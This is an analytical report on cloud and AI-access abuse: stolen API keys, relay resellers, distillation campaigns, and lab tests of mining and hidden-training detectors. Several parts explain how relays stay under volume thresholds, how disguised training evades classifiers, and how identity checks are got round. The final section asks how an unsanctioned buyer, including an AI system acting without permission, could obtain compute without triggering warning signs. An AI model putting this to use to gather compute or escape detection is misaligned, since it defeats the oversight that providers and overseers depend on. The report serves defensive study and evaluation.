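The customer is usually liable at first. Under what cloud companies call shared responsibility, the provider protects its data centres and the customer protects its own passwords and keys. A Google representative cited this principle to the Mexican developers, who said the bill would bankrupt them. Google had offered them no reduction when Maruccia reported on the case in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*.

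Other victims had mixed results in seeking refunds. A customer named Davies, who had set a $7 budget, woke up to a bill of about $18,000 and needed several days to reach a human at Google. The company then apparently waived the charge, according to Tom's Hardware. Google told Danan that it had found no evidence of fraud, and it had refused a refund by the time The Register's article appeared. *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* describes an organisation that was still disputing about $19,000 after two months. The key involved dated from 2018, long before Gemini existed.

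Google has made a formal promise only for mining. Since June 2023, it has offered customers up to $1 million in any 12-month period if it fails to warn them of a mining attack. Jess Leroy, a product director there, told Weiss that the offer was a way "to put our money where our mouth is". Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* sets out the conditions:

- The customer must subscribe to one of the two upper tiers of Google's security service.
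- The attack must have taken place on ordinary Linux machines. Windows machines, Kubernetes (a system for running packaged programs) and several other services are excluded.
- Google pays in credit, which expires after 12 months, and only for costs up to the moment it warned the customer.
- The customer must claim within 30 days of the start of the attack.

Customers must also have followed Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices*, which include having staff watch the security mailbox continuously. Google explains that attackers often start at night, at weekends or on holidays. If a warning arrives on a Friday night and nobody reads it until Monday, the customer pays for the whole weekend. An alert that a key has leaked, or that someone has connected through an anonymising network, is enough to end Google's liability, even if it doesn't mention mining.

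Because of the 30-day limit, the offer doesn't cover the miners that Google misses for longest. A customer who finds a miner after six weeks, for example, can't claim anything.

Still, the offer is better evidence of Google's confidence in its detectors than an advertisement would be, because Google loses money when they are slow. That confidence seems limited to machines whose memory its software can scan for mining programs. The offer excludes Google's services for running packaged programs (containers), and the intruders in the Amazon campaign ran some of their miners on a service of that kind. A count of successful claims would be one of the few direct measures of what a large provider misses.

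The offer doesn't cover Gemini charges, so customers whose keys thieves used for Gemini couldn't have claimed under it. When those customers have to pay, Google collects revenue from the stolen use and has less financial reason to stop it quickly. It still has other reasons to stop it, since a small business may never pay an $82,000 bill and the publicity is bad.

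## Investigations of resold access to AI models

Resold access rarely leads to the unexpected bills that reveal a stolen key, so an AI company usually has to find the resellers' accounts itself. Researchers, security firms and government agencies investigated this trade in 2026, and Anthropic published findings from its own records. Most of the evidence concerns China, where Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models but many people want to use them.

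### How a relay service works

A relay forwards its customers' requests through its own accounts, from a server in a country that the AI company serves. The AI company therefore sees the relay's account and network address, but not who wrote the request or where that person is.

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian 2026), a study for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a supply chain with several layers. Account suppliers register accounts in bulk or buy them, and other people sell these suppliers phone numbers and payment cards. A relay pools the accounts, spreads customers' requests across them and tries to retire each account before it attracts attention. Its customers include students, professors, hobbyists and companies, as well as smaller resellers who buy access wholesale. Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so if an AI company bans every account that one relay holds, the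 suppliers and customers can move to another relay.

Many of the accounts cost the relay very little. Qian lists bulk sign-ups for free credit, discounts for students and companies, leftover quota bought from other customers, and $200 monthly subscriptions shared among several people. Suppliers also open accounts with stolen cards, but Qian could not establish how many. A shared subscription paid in full every month never produces the failed or disputed charge that can expose a stolen card.

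Relays can also make money in ways their customers can't see. They can pass a request to a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. They can also keep a copy of every request and reply and sell the copies as training data. Some Chinese developers have said publicly that the real profit comes from selling this data, but Qian had no proof that relays sell it systematically.

Anthropic later found some support for the claim. In its September 2026 report on misuse, it said that the Chinese AI company SenseTime had bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors, and that another, MiniMax, had set up its own relay through a shell company. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need an account with Anthropic, so account checks couldn't detect the buyer.

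### The size of the market

Qian's study relies on desk research and informal conversations. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that much of the study's evidence is circumstantial. The study is more informative about how the trade is organised than about its size.

*An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* (skybrian) quotes at length a July 2026 article in which Matt Lenhard tried to measure demand. The ten busiest relays that Lenhard tracks had a combined 3.6 million visits a month. The number of buyers could be far smaller, because not every visit leads to a purchase and one person may visit daily. The trade is clearly not hidden, since Lenhard found price-comparison sites, commissions for bringing in new customers, and a directory that gives away API keys in a daily lottery. According to Willison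 (2026), Lenhard's main source was a Chinese-language forum thread, so the article may describe that forum's users better than the whole market.

Okta, the identity company behind Kirk's work on stolen credentials, looked at smaller services in August 2026. It found more than half a dozen advertised on criminal forums and messaging services. One had accidentally left its status page public, and the page showed 881 users, 872 of them active. Another service had fewer than 1,000 users. "Active" may only mean that the service has not closed the account, since 99% of any service's users are unlikely to be regular customers.

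The relay with 881 users says it pools AWS accounts with free welcome credit and charges customers 5% to 15% of the official price. It therefore earns $5 to $15 from each $100 of credit, and can profit only if a new account with that much credit costs it less. AWS sells access to Claude through its own cloud, so it would have the sign-up and payment details, while Anthropic would know much less about the account holder.

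Okta also examined the sign-up logs of a company that offers free trials of an AI video service. Between June 2023 and July 2026, the logs recorded more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 network addresses, about 420 from each. A company can easily spot repetition like that. More careful operators send their traffic through home internet connections, which Okta considers risky to block because honest customers use them too. The logs therefore provide good evidence about careless operators but little about careful ones.

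One seller told Okta that an account created for sale was better than a hacked one, because hacked accounts were more likely to be shut down. If so, complaints from real owners may be more effective than the companies' own checks on new accounts. However, the seller had a history of defrauding customers, and the account on offer was also a trick.

### What the customers receive

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at CISPA, a German institute for computer security, and the University of Waterloo studied relays through the code that scientists publish with their papers. They started with two major AI conferences held in 2024 and found 92 projects that used AI models through an API, 21 of which had used a relay. They then searched other public code for the relays' addresses and identified 17 relays and 187 papers that relied on them. Unidentified individuals ran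 15 of the 17 relays.

These relays had addresses that anyone could find and customers at universities. An AI company might still struggle to shut them down, because a relay's public address does not reveal which accounts it uses. The company could estimate its catch rate by buying access from a relay, tracing its own test requests to the accounts that carried them, and checking how many of those accounts it had already flagged.

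Zhang and colleagues tested three of the relays in depth from September to December 2025. They sent questions to eight models through each relay and compared the replies with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the replies matched a different model from the one advertised. Some relays appeared to answer requests for OpenAI's GPT-5 with a small, freely available model. When the team tried the method on known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions, so few of the 11 mismatches are likely to be mistakes.

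In other cases the relay seemed to use the right model, but the answers were much worse. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly when the team used Google's own service, and about 37% through the relays. The researchers suspect that the relays had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The team tested only three relays, and the model's identity was not in doubt, although Qian cites this result as evidence of swapped models in an audit of 17 relays.

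The study did not test Claude, and the team does not extend the results to the other 14 relays. If relays commonly substitute other models, a relay may have many more customers than an AI company would estimate from the relay's traffic, because the company never receives the requests sent to another model. Substitution also makes relays less useful to an unsanctioned buyer who needs the strongest model.

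### Anthropic's findings on fake-account networks

The largest published figures come from Anthropic, which can see requests and accounts that outside researchers cannot. These figures mostly concern distillation, the training of one AI model on the output of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from doing it with Claude.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One relay ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the AI companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. This is some of the clearest evidence of what Anthropic had missed,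 because all of those accounts must have passed its sign-up checks and stayed open long enough to overlap.

Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Either the campaign continued for some time after Anthropic noticed it, or Anthropic reconstructed this episode from earlier records. Anthropic may have left the accounts open to learn more about them. A company can detect a network well before shutting it down.

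In June, Anthropic told US senators about a larger campaign. It blamed Qwen, the AI laboratory of the Chinese technology group Alibaba (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts from 22 April to 5 June (*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

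The September report puts Alibaba's total at more than 151 million exchanges from May to July. The June count did not include at least 122 million of these. If all of them took place after 5 June, traffic averaged about 2.2 million exchanges a day, more than three times the earlier rate, even though Anthropic had already identified the campaign. If some took place earlier, Anthropic had not yet linked them to Alibaba when it wrote to the senators, despite investigating the company at the time.

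### Exchanges per account

Anthropic gives both exchanges and accounts for six campaigns or parts of campaigns. The last two columns are calculated from its figures.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined | Not given | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | Not known |
| Alibaba, in the June letter | 45 days | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
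| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
| Zhipu, extracting Claude's reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |

The average account made about 150 times as many requests a day at Alibaba's peak as in the Moonshot case. A limit of 500 requests a day would have flagged the average account at Alibaba's peak, but the average Moonshot account was far below that limit. A limit low enough to catch Moonshot's accounts would also flag a large number of honest customers, since a programmer using an AI coding tool can make six requests in a few minutes.

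The daily averages are rough. Relays replace banned accounts, so fewer accounts may have been open on any one day, each handling more requests than the table shows. If Moonshot's accounts lasted two days each, for example, they averaged 28 requests a day instead of six. Accounts in a shared pool may also have handled other customers' requests. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days but did not say whether all of them went through the 273 accounts. If they all did, Zhipu's average would be nearly four times higher.

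Even so, the spread suggests that volume alone is a poor way to detect relays. An operator can cheaply add accounts to reduce the traffic on each one. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) nevertheless recommends that AI companies run several checks based on volume, such as looking for accounts that use far more than their subscription fee would suggest or that reach their maximum usage immediately after opening. These checks should work well against an operator who tries to get as much as possible from each account before losing it, but they would probably have missed most of Moonshot's accounts.

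Providers can detect these accounts by what they have in common, even when no single account looks suspicious. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. In other cases, hundreds of accounts together sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times. On its own, the prompt would have looked like an ordinary request for data analysis.

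Repeated prompts would have been less useful in the Moonshot case. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from its own customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. These requests were as varied as those of any other group of customers. Anthropic says it links accounts to a relay by looking for irregular activity in metadata, the technical details that accompany requests. It does not explain which details exposed Moonshot, presumably because that would help others avoid detection.

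The table includes only campaigns that Anthropic found, so a relay with even less traffic per account and fewer shared details would be less likely to appear in it. Retrospective searches give some idea of what everyday controls miss. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions in adversary countries, it found about 35 separate research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. In another case, a researcher in a region that Anthropic does not serve exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks.

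### Who was behind the accounts

Anthropic's evidence that the accounts were fraudulent is probably stronger than its evidence about who used them. It attributed the February campaigns by matching network addresses, infrastructure and metadata, in some cases with help from other companies. It says it traced the metadata to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic has not published the underlying records.

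Relays make it harder to attribute requests to a particular company because their customers share accounts. Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House, which issued a memo on distillation in April 2026, wrongly treated the relays as tools that a few AI companies had built for distillation. Qian says the relays serve a much larger public that wants cheap access to good models. If Anthropic attributed a whole pool of accounts to the pool's best-known customer, it would overstate that customer's share of the requests. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, and distillation requests look different from most people's use of a chatbot.

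The US agencies also accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu, and a sixth company, StepFun. Their agreement with Anthropic may not be independent, since US AI companies hold most of the relevant records and may have shared them with the agencies. The advisory also gives dates that can't all be right. It states that DeepSeek used output from GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but R1 came out in early 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. DeepSeek later updated its models, which might explain part of the discrepancy.

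Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese newspaper Global Times before it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's technological progress and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry. Other critics called Anthropic hypocritical because AI companies train models on copyrighted work, or suspected it of seeking tighter regulation of its Chinese competitors. These objections concern Anthropic's motives and whether distillation is wrong, rather than the numbers of accounts or exchanges. Even if they are valid, an account opened under a false name would still be illegitimate.

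### Bans on whole networks

Anthropic says it now tries to trace relay accounts to an organisation and act against everything that organisation uses, rather than dealing with the accounts one by one. This should be more effective than individual bans, which relays can get around by opening more accounts. It could also explain part of the large increase in Anthropic's ban totals in early 2026, although the 25,000 accounts in the letter about Alibaba would be only 0.2% of the total.

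The Alibaba case shows the limits of this approach. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. The US agencies say Chinese AI companies use systems that switch automatically to a different route when one is blocked. A large buyer can keep several interchangeable relays ready. To cut the buyer off, Anthropic would have to find and ban all of them at about the same time.

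Qian claims that suppliers can set up a replacement "within hours" of a ban. The claim comes from a study based on informal conversations, and relay operators have an obvious reason to overstate their reliability. Anthropic reports that it "disrupted" the campaigns, but its own cases broadly support Qian's claim. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude, and worked with partners to take down the relays involved. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under fresh identities to develop the platform further.

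Scientists on that platform also kept using Claude through partner companies with zero data retention, which means the AI company does not keep the content of requests. Anthropic may be unable to review those requests later, even if it has good methods for linking accounts.

Bans still have some effect. A relay's customers lose access for a while, possibly in the middle of a long task, and the relay has to pay for new accounts. Four of the 17 relays that Zhang and colleagues identified had shut down by the time they finished their paper, but nobody knows whether bans caused this. The operators may also have feared the Chinese authorities, who require AI services to register, or found the business unprofitable.

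Prices offer another way to judge enforcement from outside, because relays would have to charge more if bans made accounts scarce. In the spring of 2026, Qian found that one yuan, about 14 US cents, typically bought a dollar's worth of Claude. In July, Lenhard's article described a package worth $3,333 at official prices that cost 425 yuan. That is about $60, or less than two cents per dollar. The article gives the rate as $0.13 per dollar, but the 0.13 is apparently in yuan. Okta's report in August still put typical discounts at 70% to 90%.

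These prices do not suggest that bans had made access scarce, but they are an imperfect measure of scarcity. A relay can keep its advertised price low by using a cheaper model or selling its customers' data. A very low price may also be part of a fraud in which the buyer gets little or nothing.

Okta reported the services it found to Anthropic, AWS, Google and Cloudflare. Cloudflare, which protects websites and hides the location of their servers, put a phishing warning in front of one relay's site, but by 16 July had declined to act against another address that the relay used.

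Criminals were also buying resold access after Anthropic's September report. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency did not attribute the whole increase to resold access. An attacker who loses access through a relay can switch to an open model, which nobody can withdraw.

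AI companies can also make stolen output less valuable instead of trying to ban every account. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful than the full reasoning for training another model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect answers to cybersecurity problems from Fable, then gave up because of the model's safeguards and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model. The safeguards worked without Anthropic having to identify every account, but they protected only Fable.

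The US agencies go further and suggest subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, so as not to alert them that they have been caught. Honest customers flagged by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why, and would have no ban to appeal.

### Identity checks and borrowed identities

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government identity document and a live photograph. According to Qian, no other major consumer AI service had checks this strict. Anthropic requires the check when it suspects that an account belongs to a reseller or someone in an unsupported country, and bans users who fail it. Qian, who was still using Claude in mainland China through a connection in Singapore, had not been asked to take it.

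The check usually follows a suspicion, so it can't do much to find accounts that look normal. It mainly helps Anthropic make better decisions about accounts it has already flagged. An honest customer can prove who they are instead of losing the account, while a reseller with thousands of accounts has to produce a different face for each one. The biggest campaign Anthropic has measured ran from May to July, after the checks began, so they were not enough to stop it, though some of its accounts may never have been checked.

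Suppliers have also found ways to pass identity checks. Qian describes forged documents and faces made with AI, and a trade in the identities of real people. Agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and recruit people to complete the checks in person. This part of the study relies on informal conversations and desk research, and Qian gives no figure for how many Claude accounts use borrowed identities. Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by scanning their irises, is a better-documented precedent. Middlemen sold scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30 each.

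Paying even $30 for an identity would make a big difference to some relays. The relay that Okta studied earns at most $15 from an account with $100 of free credit, so it would lose money if it had to buy an identity for every account. In the Moonshot case, each account made about 56 requests in ten days, so a $30 identity would have added 54 cents to the cost of each request. With 1,150 exchanges per account, as in the letter about Alibaba, the same identity would have added less than three cents per exchange.

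If AI companies checked every customer's identity, relays would have to pay for an identity for each account. This would give them a reason to use fewer accounts and send more requests through each, which would make them easier to detect by volume. Checking only suspicious accounts has the opposite effect, because a relay can avoid paying for identities by keeping each account's usage low. But AI companies would lose some honest customers by checking everybody, including people who have no suitable document or don't want to send a photograph of their face.

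Lenhard expects stricter checks at Anthropic and its competitors to push the abuse towards businesses that build products on their models, such as companies with customer-service chatbots. Those businesses pay for every request and usually know less about fraud than the AI companies do. Qian warns that the people who lend their faces are also at risk, because criminals can reuse the same documents and photographs to open bank accounts or apply for loans, and the person in the photograph may be held responsible.

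## Laboratory tests of usage detectors and sign-up checks

In laboratory tests, researchers run cryptocurrency miners themselves, so they can measure how many a detector misses and how often it flags a legitimate program. Field evidence can't provide these error rates. Researchers can also test companies' sign-up checks by trying to get past them.

### Detecting miners

Mining is unusually easy to recognise because a mining program repeats the same calculation for as long as it runs. Each currency's rules prescribe the calculation, and a miner who used a different one would earn nothing. According to *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025), changing the calculation would require revising those rules, whereas miners can much more easily change how their programs communicate with a mining pool. A detector that monitors the processor should therefore be harder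 to evade than one that monitors network traffic.

Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, looked for this repetition with hardware performance counters, processor registers that count events such as failed look-ups in the processor's fast memory. On each of two laptops, they ran miners for 11 currencies and 11 demanding but ordinary tasks, including video calls, 3D rendering and a computer game. They collected 1,100 samples per laptop, half from miners. Their best classifier was right every time on one laptop and 99.9% of the time on the other. Five-second samples worked almost as well as 30-second ones. Accuracy also stayed above 99% on a Bitcoin mining program that was not in the classifier's training data.

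The test was too small to establish a very low false-positive rate. The classifier judged about 550 samples of ordinary work on each laptop over ten rounds of testing. Even if it made no mistakes, the actual false-positive rate could be about 0.5%, and at that rate a provider that checked a million machines would wrongly flag 5,000. The samples also came from only 11 ordinary programs, each running alone on a freshly restarted laptop, while a cloud provider's customers run a much wider variety. A profile made on one type of processor did not work on another, so a provider would need new data for every type it rents out.

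The same kind of counter is much worse at detecting other malicious software. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters*, tried to separate 962 malicious programs from 962 harmless ones. Their best method had an F1 score of about 85%. F1 combines the share of malicious programs detected with the share of alarms that are correct. The near-perfect results for mining are probably due more to mining's repetitiveness than to the counters.

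A provider can also find miners with data that it already collects for billing. Solanas, Hernandez-Castro and Dutta (2014), in *Detecting fraudulent activity in a cloud using privacy-friendly data aggregates*, recorded processor, disk and network use every five seconds on a cloud of three small computers. They ran Bitcoin and Litecoin miners, a standard set of data-processing jobs, heavy calculations and an attack that flooded another machine with traffic, and simulated a network failure. Their best classifier correctly labelled 97.5% of 36,004 samples. That figure covers all the activities together, so it does not show how much of the mining the classifier caught or how often it mistook other activity for mining.

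Heavy calculations were the hardest to tell apart from mining, since both kept the processor busy. The main difference was that miners exchanged a steady flow of data with their pool, while the calculations used the network very little. Because this method measures the amount of traffic and ignores its destination, it might still work on miners like the PurpleUrchin group, who hid the pool behind their own server. However, an honest customer whose calculations send out a steady flow of results could look like a miner. Solanas and colleagues expected accuracy to fall as they added more kinds of work.

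At 97.5% accuracy, the classifier would make about 18 mistakes per machine every hour. Solanas and colleagues therefore proposed judging an hour of samples together. With the right threshold, this removed all the errors, but they chose and tested the threshold on the same data. They presented the method as a first filter for choosing which machines to examine more closely.

*CryptoGuard* (2025) describes a more recent detector for Linux machines in the cloud. The detector first looks for signs of mining across the whole machine, then examines individual programs. In tests with 123 samples of mining malware, the two stages had F1 scores of 96% and 92%, and the detector used 0.06% of the machine's capacity. These scores are lower than those of Gangwal and colleagues, but they are probably a better guide to what a provider could achieve because the malware came from real attackers.

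The study also notes that mining can be lawful, so a provider that finds a miner still has to decide whether the customer is doing anything wrong. This is often easy to decide. Google bans mining on free trials. Microsoft found that mining on rented machines loses money, so even a miner with a paying account is unlikely to be honest.

### Recognising AI work on GPUs

Several proposals for regulating AI depend on knowing when somebody is training a model (adjusting its parameters) rather than running a finished one (inference). Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a few basic readings from a GPU can distinguish the two. Once a second, they recorded the GPU's power use, temperature, memory use and several similar measures, none of which reveals the customer's data or program. They made 1,404 recordings on nine types of Nvidia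 GPU: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as mining and video processing.

The classifier correctly identified whether a GPU was training a model 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If that 3.06% rate applied to every 30-second window, a customer running a chatbot on one GPU all day would be flagged about 88 times. The errors probably cluster in a few kinds of work, so some honest customers would be flagged far more often and most hardly ever.

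Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator and a cloud provider to use the classifier differently. A regulator looking for secret training would accept more false positives to avoid missing any, whereas a provider would probably set a higher threshold to avoid flagging its customers. At that higher threshold, the same detector would have a lower catch rate.

The method works because training requires about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. During training, the GPU has to work backwards after each pass through the model to calculate how the parameters should change. But a single snapshot is not enough to tell the two apart, because about 35% of 286 inference set-ups fell in the same range as training on a standard measure of how a program uses a chip. The classifier therefore relies heavily on how the readings change over time.

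Other GPU readings can help identify miners. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) recorded training, inference and a stand-in for a mining program on one Nvidia GPU. During the simulated mining, the chip's reported activity did not match its clock speed. A provider might catch this mismatch by comparing several readings, but could miss it by checking only the reported activity. No one else was using the GPU during the test, though, and in a cloud several customers may share one. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), the software that divides a GPU among customers also hides detailed readings, which makes it harder to tell who is using the chip and for what.

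### Tests against disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to evade the classifier. Over five rounds, they disguised training as other work in 20 ways and then retrained the classifier on the results. The original classifier, trained only on undisguised work, did badly against many of these disguises and never detected training hidden by one of them. After retraining on the other disguises, it detected an average of 95.2% of the training hidden by a kind of disguise left out of its training.

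These averages exclude the two kinds of disguise that the researchers designed using knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. The classifier detected one 87% of the time and the other 43% of the time. After training on examples of all 20 kinds of disguise, it detected every kind every time. A provider can't count on having such examples, because it must first catch someone using a new disguise or invent that disguise on its own.

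Training that used several GPUs was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging because serious training needs many GPUs, but the tests covered only single machines with up to eight GPUs. They did not include chips from other manufacturers, services that answer many users at once, or opponents who write their own low-level GPU code.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single GPU and recorded five seconds at a time, because whoever controls the machine might falsify the GPU's own readings. A classifier used the recordings to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for AI models not in its training data. It detected at least 99% of the training hidden by three of four disguises. For the fourth, it detected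 between 48% and 88%, depending on the model.

An extra rule raised the lowest figure to 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for that disguise, so 98% is not a fair estimate of how the probe would perform against a new disguise. They also used only one GPU. A cloud provider could install probes more easily than a regulator could, since it owns the data centre, but it has less need for them because its customers usually don't control the hardware.

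The four methods of disguising the training made it 28% to 69% slower than ordinary training of the same model, so a customer who paid by the hour would spend roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as much to finish the same job. Someone using a hijacked account wouldn't pay the extra cost but would need to keep access to it for longer.

### Why recognising AI work does not reveal fraud

Unlike mining, AI training gives a provider no reason to suspect theft, because it is one of the main uses of rented GPUs. A paying startup and a fraudster with a stolen card would produce the same power readings if they trained the same model.

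The classifier's result becomes useful when the provider can compare it with the customer's history, stated purpose or legal obligations, which supply the evidence of wrongdoing. A provider would have reason to question a customer who obtained a large GPU quota for rendering films but spent a month training a language model, or a shop that had only ever hosted a website and then began training one. If a law required providers to report large training runs, a classifier could help find customers who had not declared theirs.

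These detectors would be almost useless against relays. When a relay forwards a barred buyer's request to Anthropic, the model runs on machines Anthropic already controls, and a request for programming help uses the GPU in much the same way whoever sends it. The same is true of requests made with a stolen API key.

### Opening free accounts in bulk

Sign-up checks have received less testing of this kind. The best-known demonstration dates from August 2014, when Rob Ragan and Oscar Salazar of the security company Bishop Fox showed at the Black Hat security conference that they could open free cloud accounts automatically and control them as a group. Black Hat's *CloudBots* (2014) gives the total cost as zero dollars. Peters's *CloudBot* (2014) reports that they created 1,000 accounts at roughly 150 services, mostly small companies, startups and resellers of larger clouds.

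Two-thirds of the services the researchers examined checked only an email address. According to Ragan in eWeek's *How to Prevent Automated Cloud Fraud* (2014), puzzles, phone codes and card checks could also be bypassed. Some companies had already noticed the problem. Certain services had suspended their free trials before the researchers could try their software on them, and one company blamed suspected abuse by hackers.

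The demonstration showed that weak checks were common, but it did not measure how well any one company detected abuse. The researchers opened an average of only about seven accounts per service, few enough that even a careful company might have overlooked them. Peters does not report how many sign-ups failed or how long the accounts survived. The test also left out most of the large providers. The later PurpleUrchin case is much better evidence of what one company could miss.

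Ragan and Salazar suggested that companies turn on extra checks only when sign-ups surge, for example from 100 a day to 1,000 in ten minutes. Honest customers would then face the extra checks only occasionally. At its peak, the PurpleUrchin group created three to five accounts a minute at GitHub. That rate would have quickly exposed the group at a company with 100 sign-ups a day, but it might not stand out at a service as large as GitHub.

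They also suggested that small providers let people sign up with an existing account at a bigger company, such as Facebook, and leave the checking to that company. AWS, a large provider, adopted a version of this idea in October 2026.

### The price of a phone check

People who control large numbers of SIM cards sell fraudsters the codes that companies text to new users. A research team at the University of Cambridge described this trade in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) and built an index of daily code prices for more than 500 online platforms in 197 countries.

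Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* reports average prices of 8 US cents for a code that opens a Facebook or Shopify account, 10 cents for X or Instagram, and 12 cents for Amazon. Codes for WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the phone number, cost more. These services are mainly social networks and shops, and the Amazon price may not apply to AWS. A cloud provider that rejected numbers from known sellers might push the price up.

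Even a cheap check can stop abuse that earns very little. Morin's figures imply that a free GitHub account produced about two cents' worth of cryptocurrency a month. If each account had required a code that cost eight cents, a miner would have needed four months to earn the money back, but PurpleUrchin's accounts seem to have lasted only days or weeks.

The same check would hardly affect a reseller of AI access. The relay that Okta studied earns $5 to $15 from each account with $100 of free credit, so a 12-cent code would cost it less than 3% of that income. Even at ten times the price, the code would cost less than a quarter of it.

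The index does not measure how many fake accounts get through, because a seller gets paid when the code arrives and the platform may ban the account an hour later for another reason. But steady sales at such prices would be hard to explain if most of the accounts were useless to buyers.

### From the laboratory to a live service

Half of the samples in the laptop experiment came from miners. On a live service the share is much smaller, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones, as with Stripe's figures on abusive sign-ups. Engineers who described their own mining detector for the Cloud Security Alliance said their two main difficulties were the shortage of real examples and the risk of many false positives.

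Harmless anomalies are also common in real clouds, according to *CloudShield* (2021), and lead to "false-alarm fatigue", in which staff stop taking alarms seriously. When Google introduced the memory scanner behind its later promise to reimburse victims of mining, it left the scanner off by default to avoid false positives, according to The Record's *Google Cloud adds new cryptomining threat detection capability*. Customers who didn't know about the scanner or didn't turn it on didn't benefit from its accuracy.

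Real opponents may also behave less predictably than those in the tests. Gangwal and colleagues assumed that miners want the highest possible profit and will not slow down to avoid detection. But intruders who mined in Tesla's Amazon cloud account appear to have deliberately kept processor use low, according to Fortune (2018). Slow mining makes sense for someone who pays nothing for the machine and expects to keep it longer by avoiding notice. The delays that Li and colleagues proposed for build services avoid part of this problem because they do not depend on detection.

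Customers' privacy limits what a provider can measure. Solanas and colleagues chose billing data so that a provider could see that a company was doing heavy calculations without learning what it was calculating. Processor counters reveal more than billing data. Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024) treat the counters as a leak through which a cloud provider could learn about a customer's private work, even when the customer's machine encrypts its memory, and they built a defence against such leaks.

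If providers adopted such defences, detectors that rely on the counters would probably work less well, and scanners that search memory for miners would have trouble reading encrypted memory. A probe on the power cable would still work. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which physical signals from a chip revealed the structure and parameters of the AI model running on it. For some customers, the model is the most valuable thing they own.

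## What the record implies for an unsanctioned buyer of AI compute

Nearly everyone in the court cases and incident reports was stealing. Some abandoned their bills, others ran up charges on a stranger's account, and many used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. An unsanctioned buyer of AI compute might do none of these things. A company in a country that the provider does not serve may have enough money to pay its bills and want only to train or run models. An AI system acting without permission would first have to get money, but could then pay like any other customer. Nobody has published a test of how often providers catch buyers who pay in full, so the best evidence is a comparison with the people who were caught.

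### The warning signs that payment removes

The table lists the signs that exposed abuse in the documented cases, with a judgement on whether a buyer paying with its own money would also produce them.

| Warning sign | Example | Would a paying buyer produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bill or failed charge | AWS suspended Ho's account over a debt | No |
| Complaint from a cardholder or account owner | Victims found Gemini charges they had not made | No |
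| Mining traffic | Microsoft treats it as a strong sign of compromise | Only if the buyer mines |
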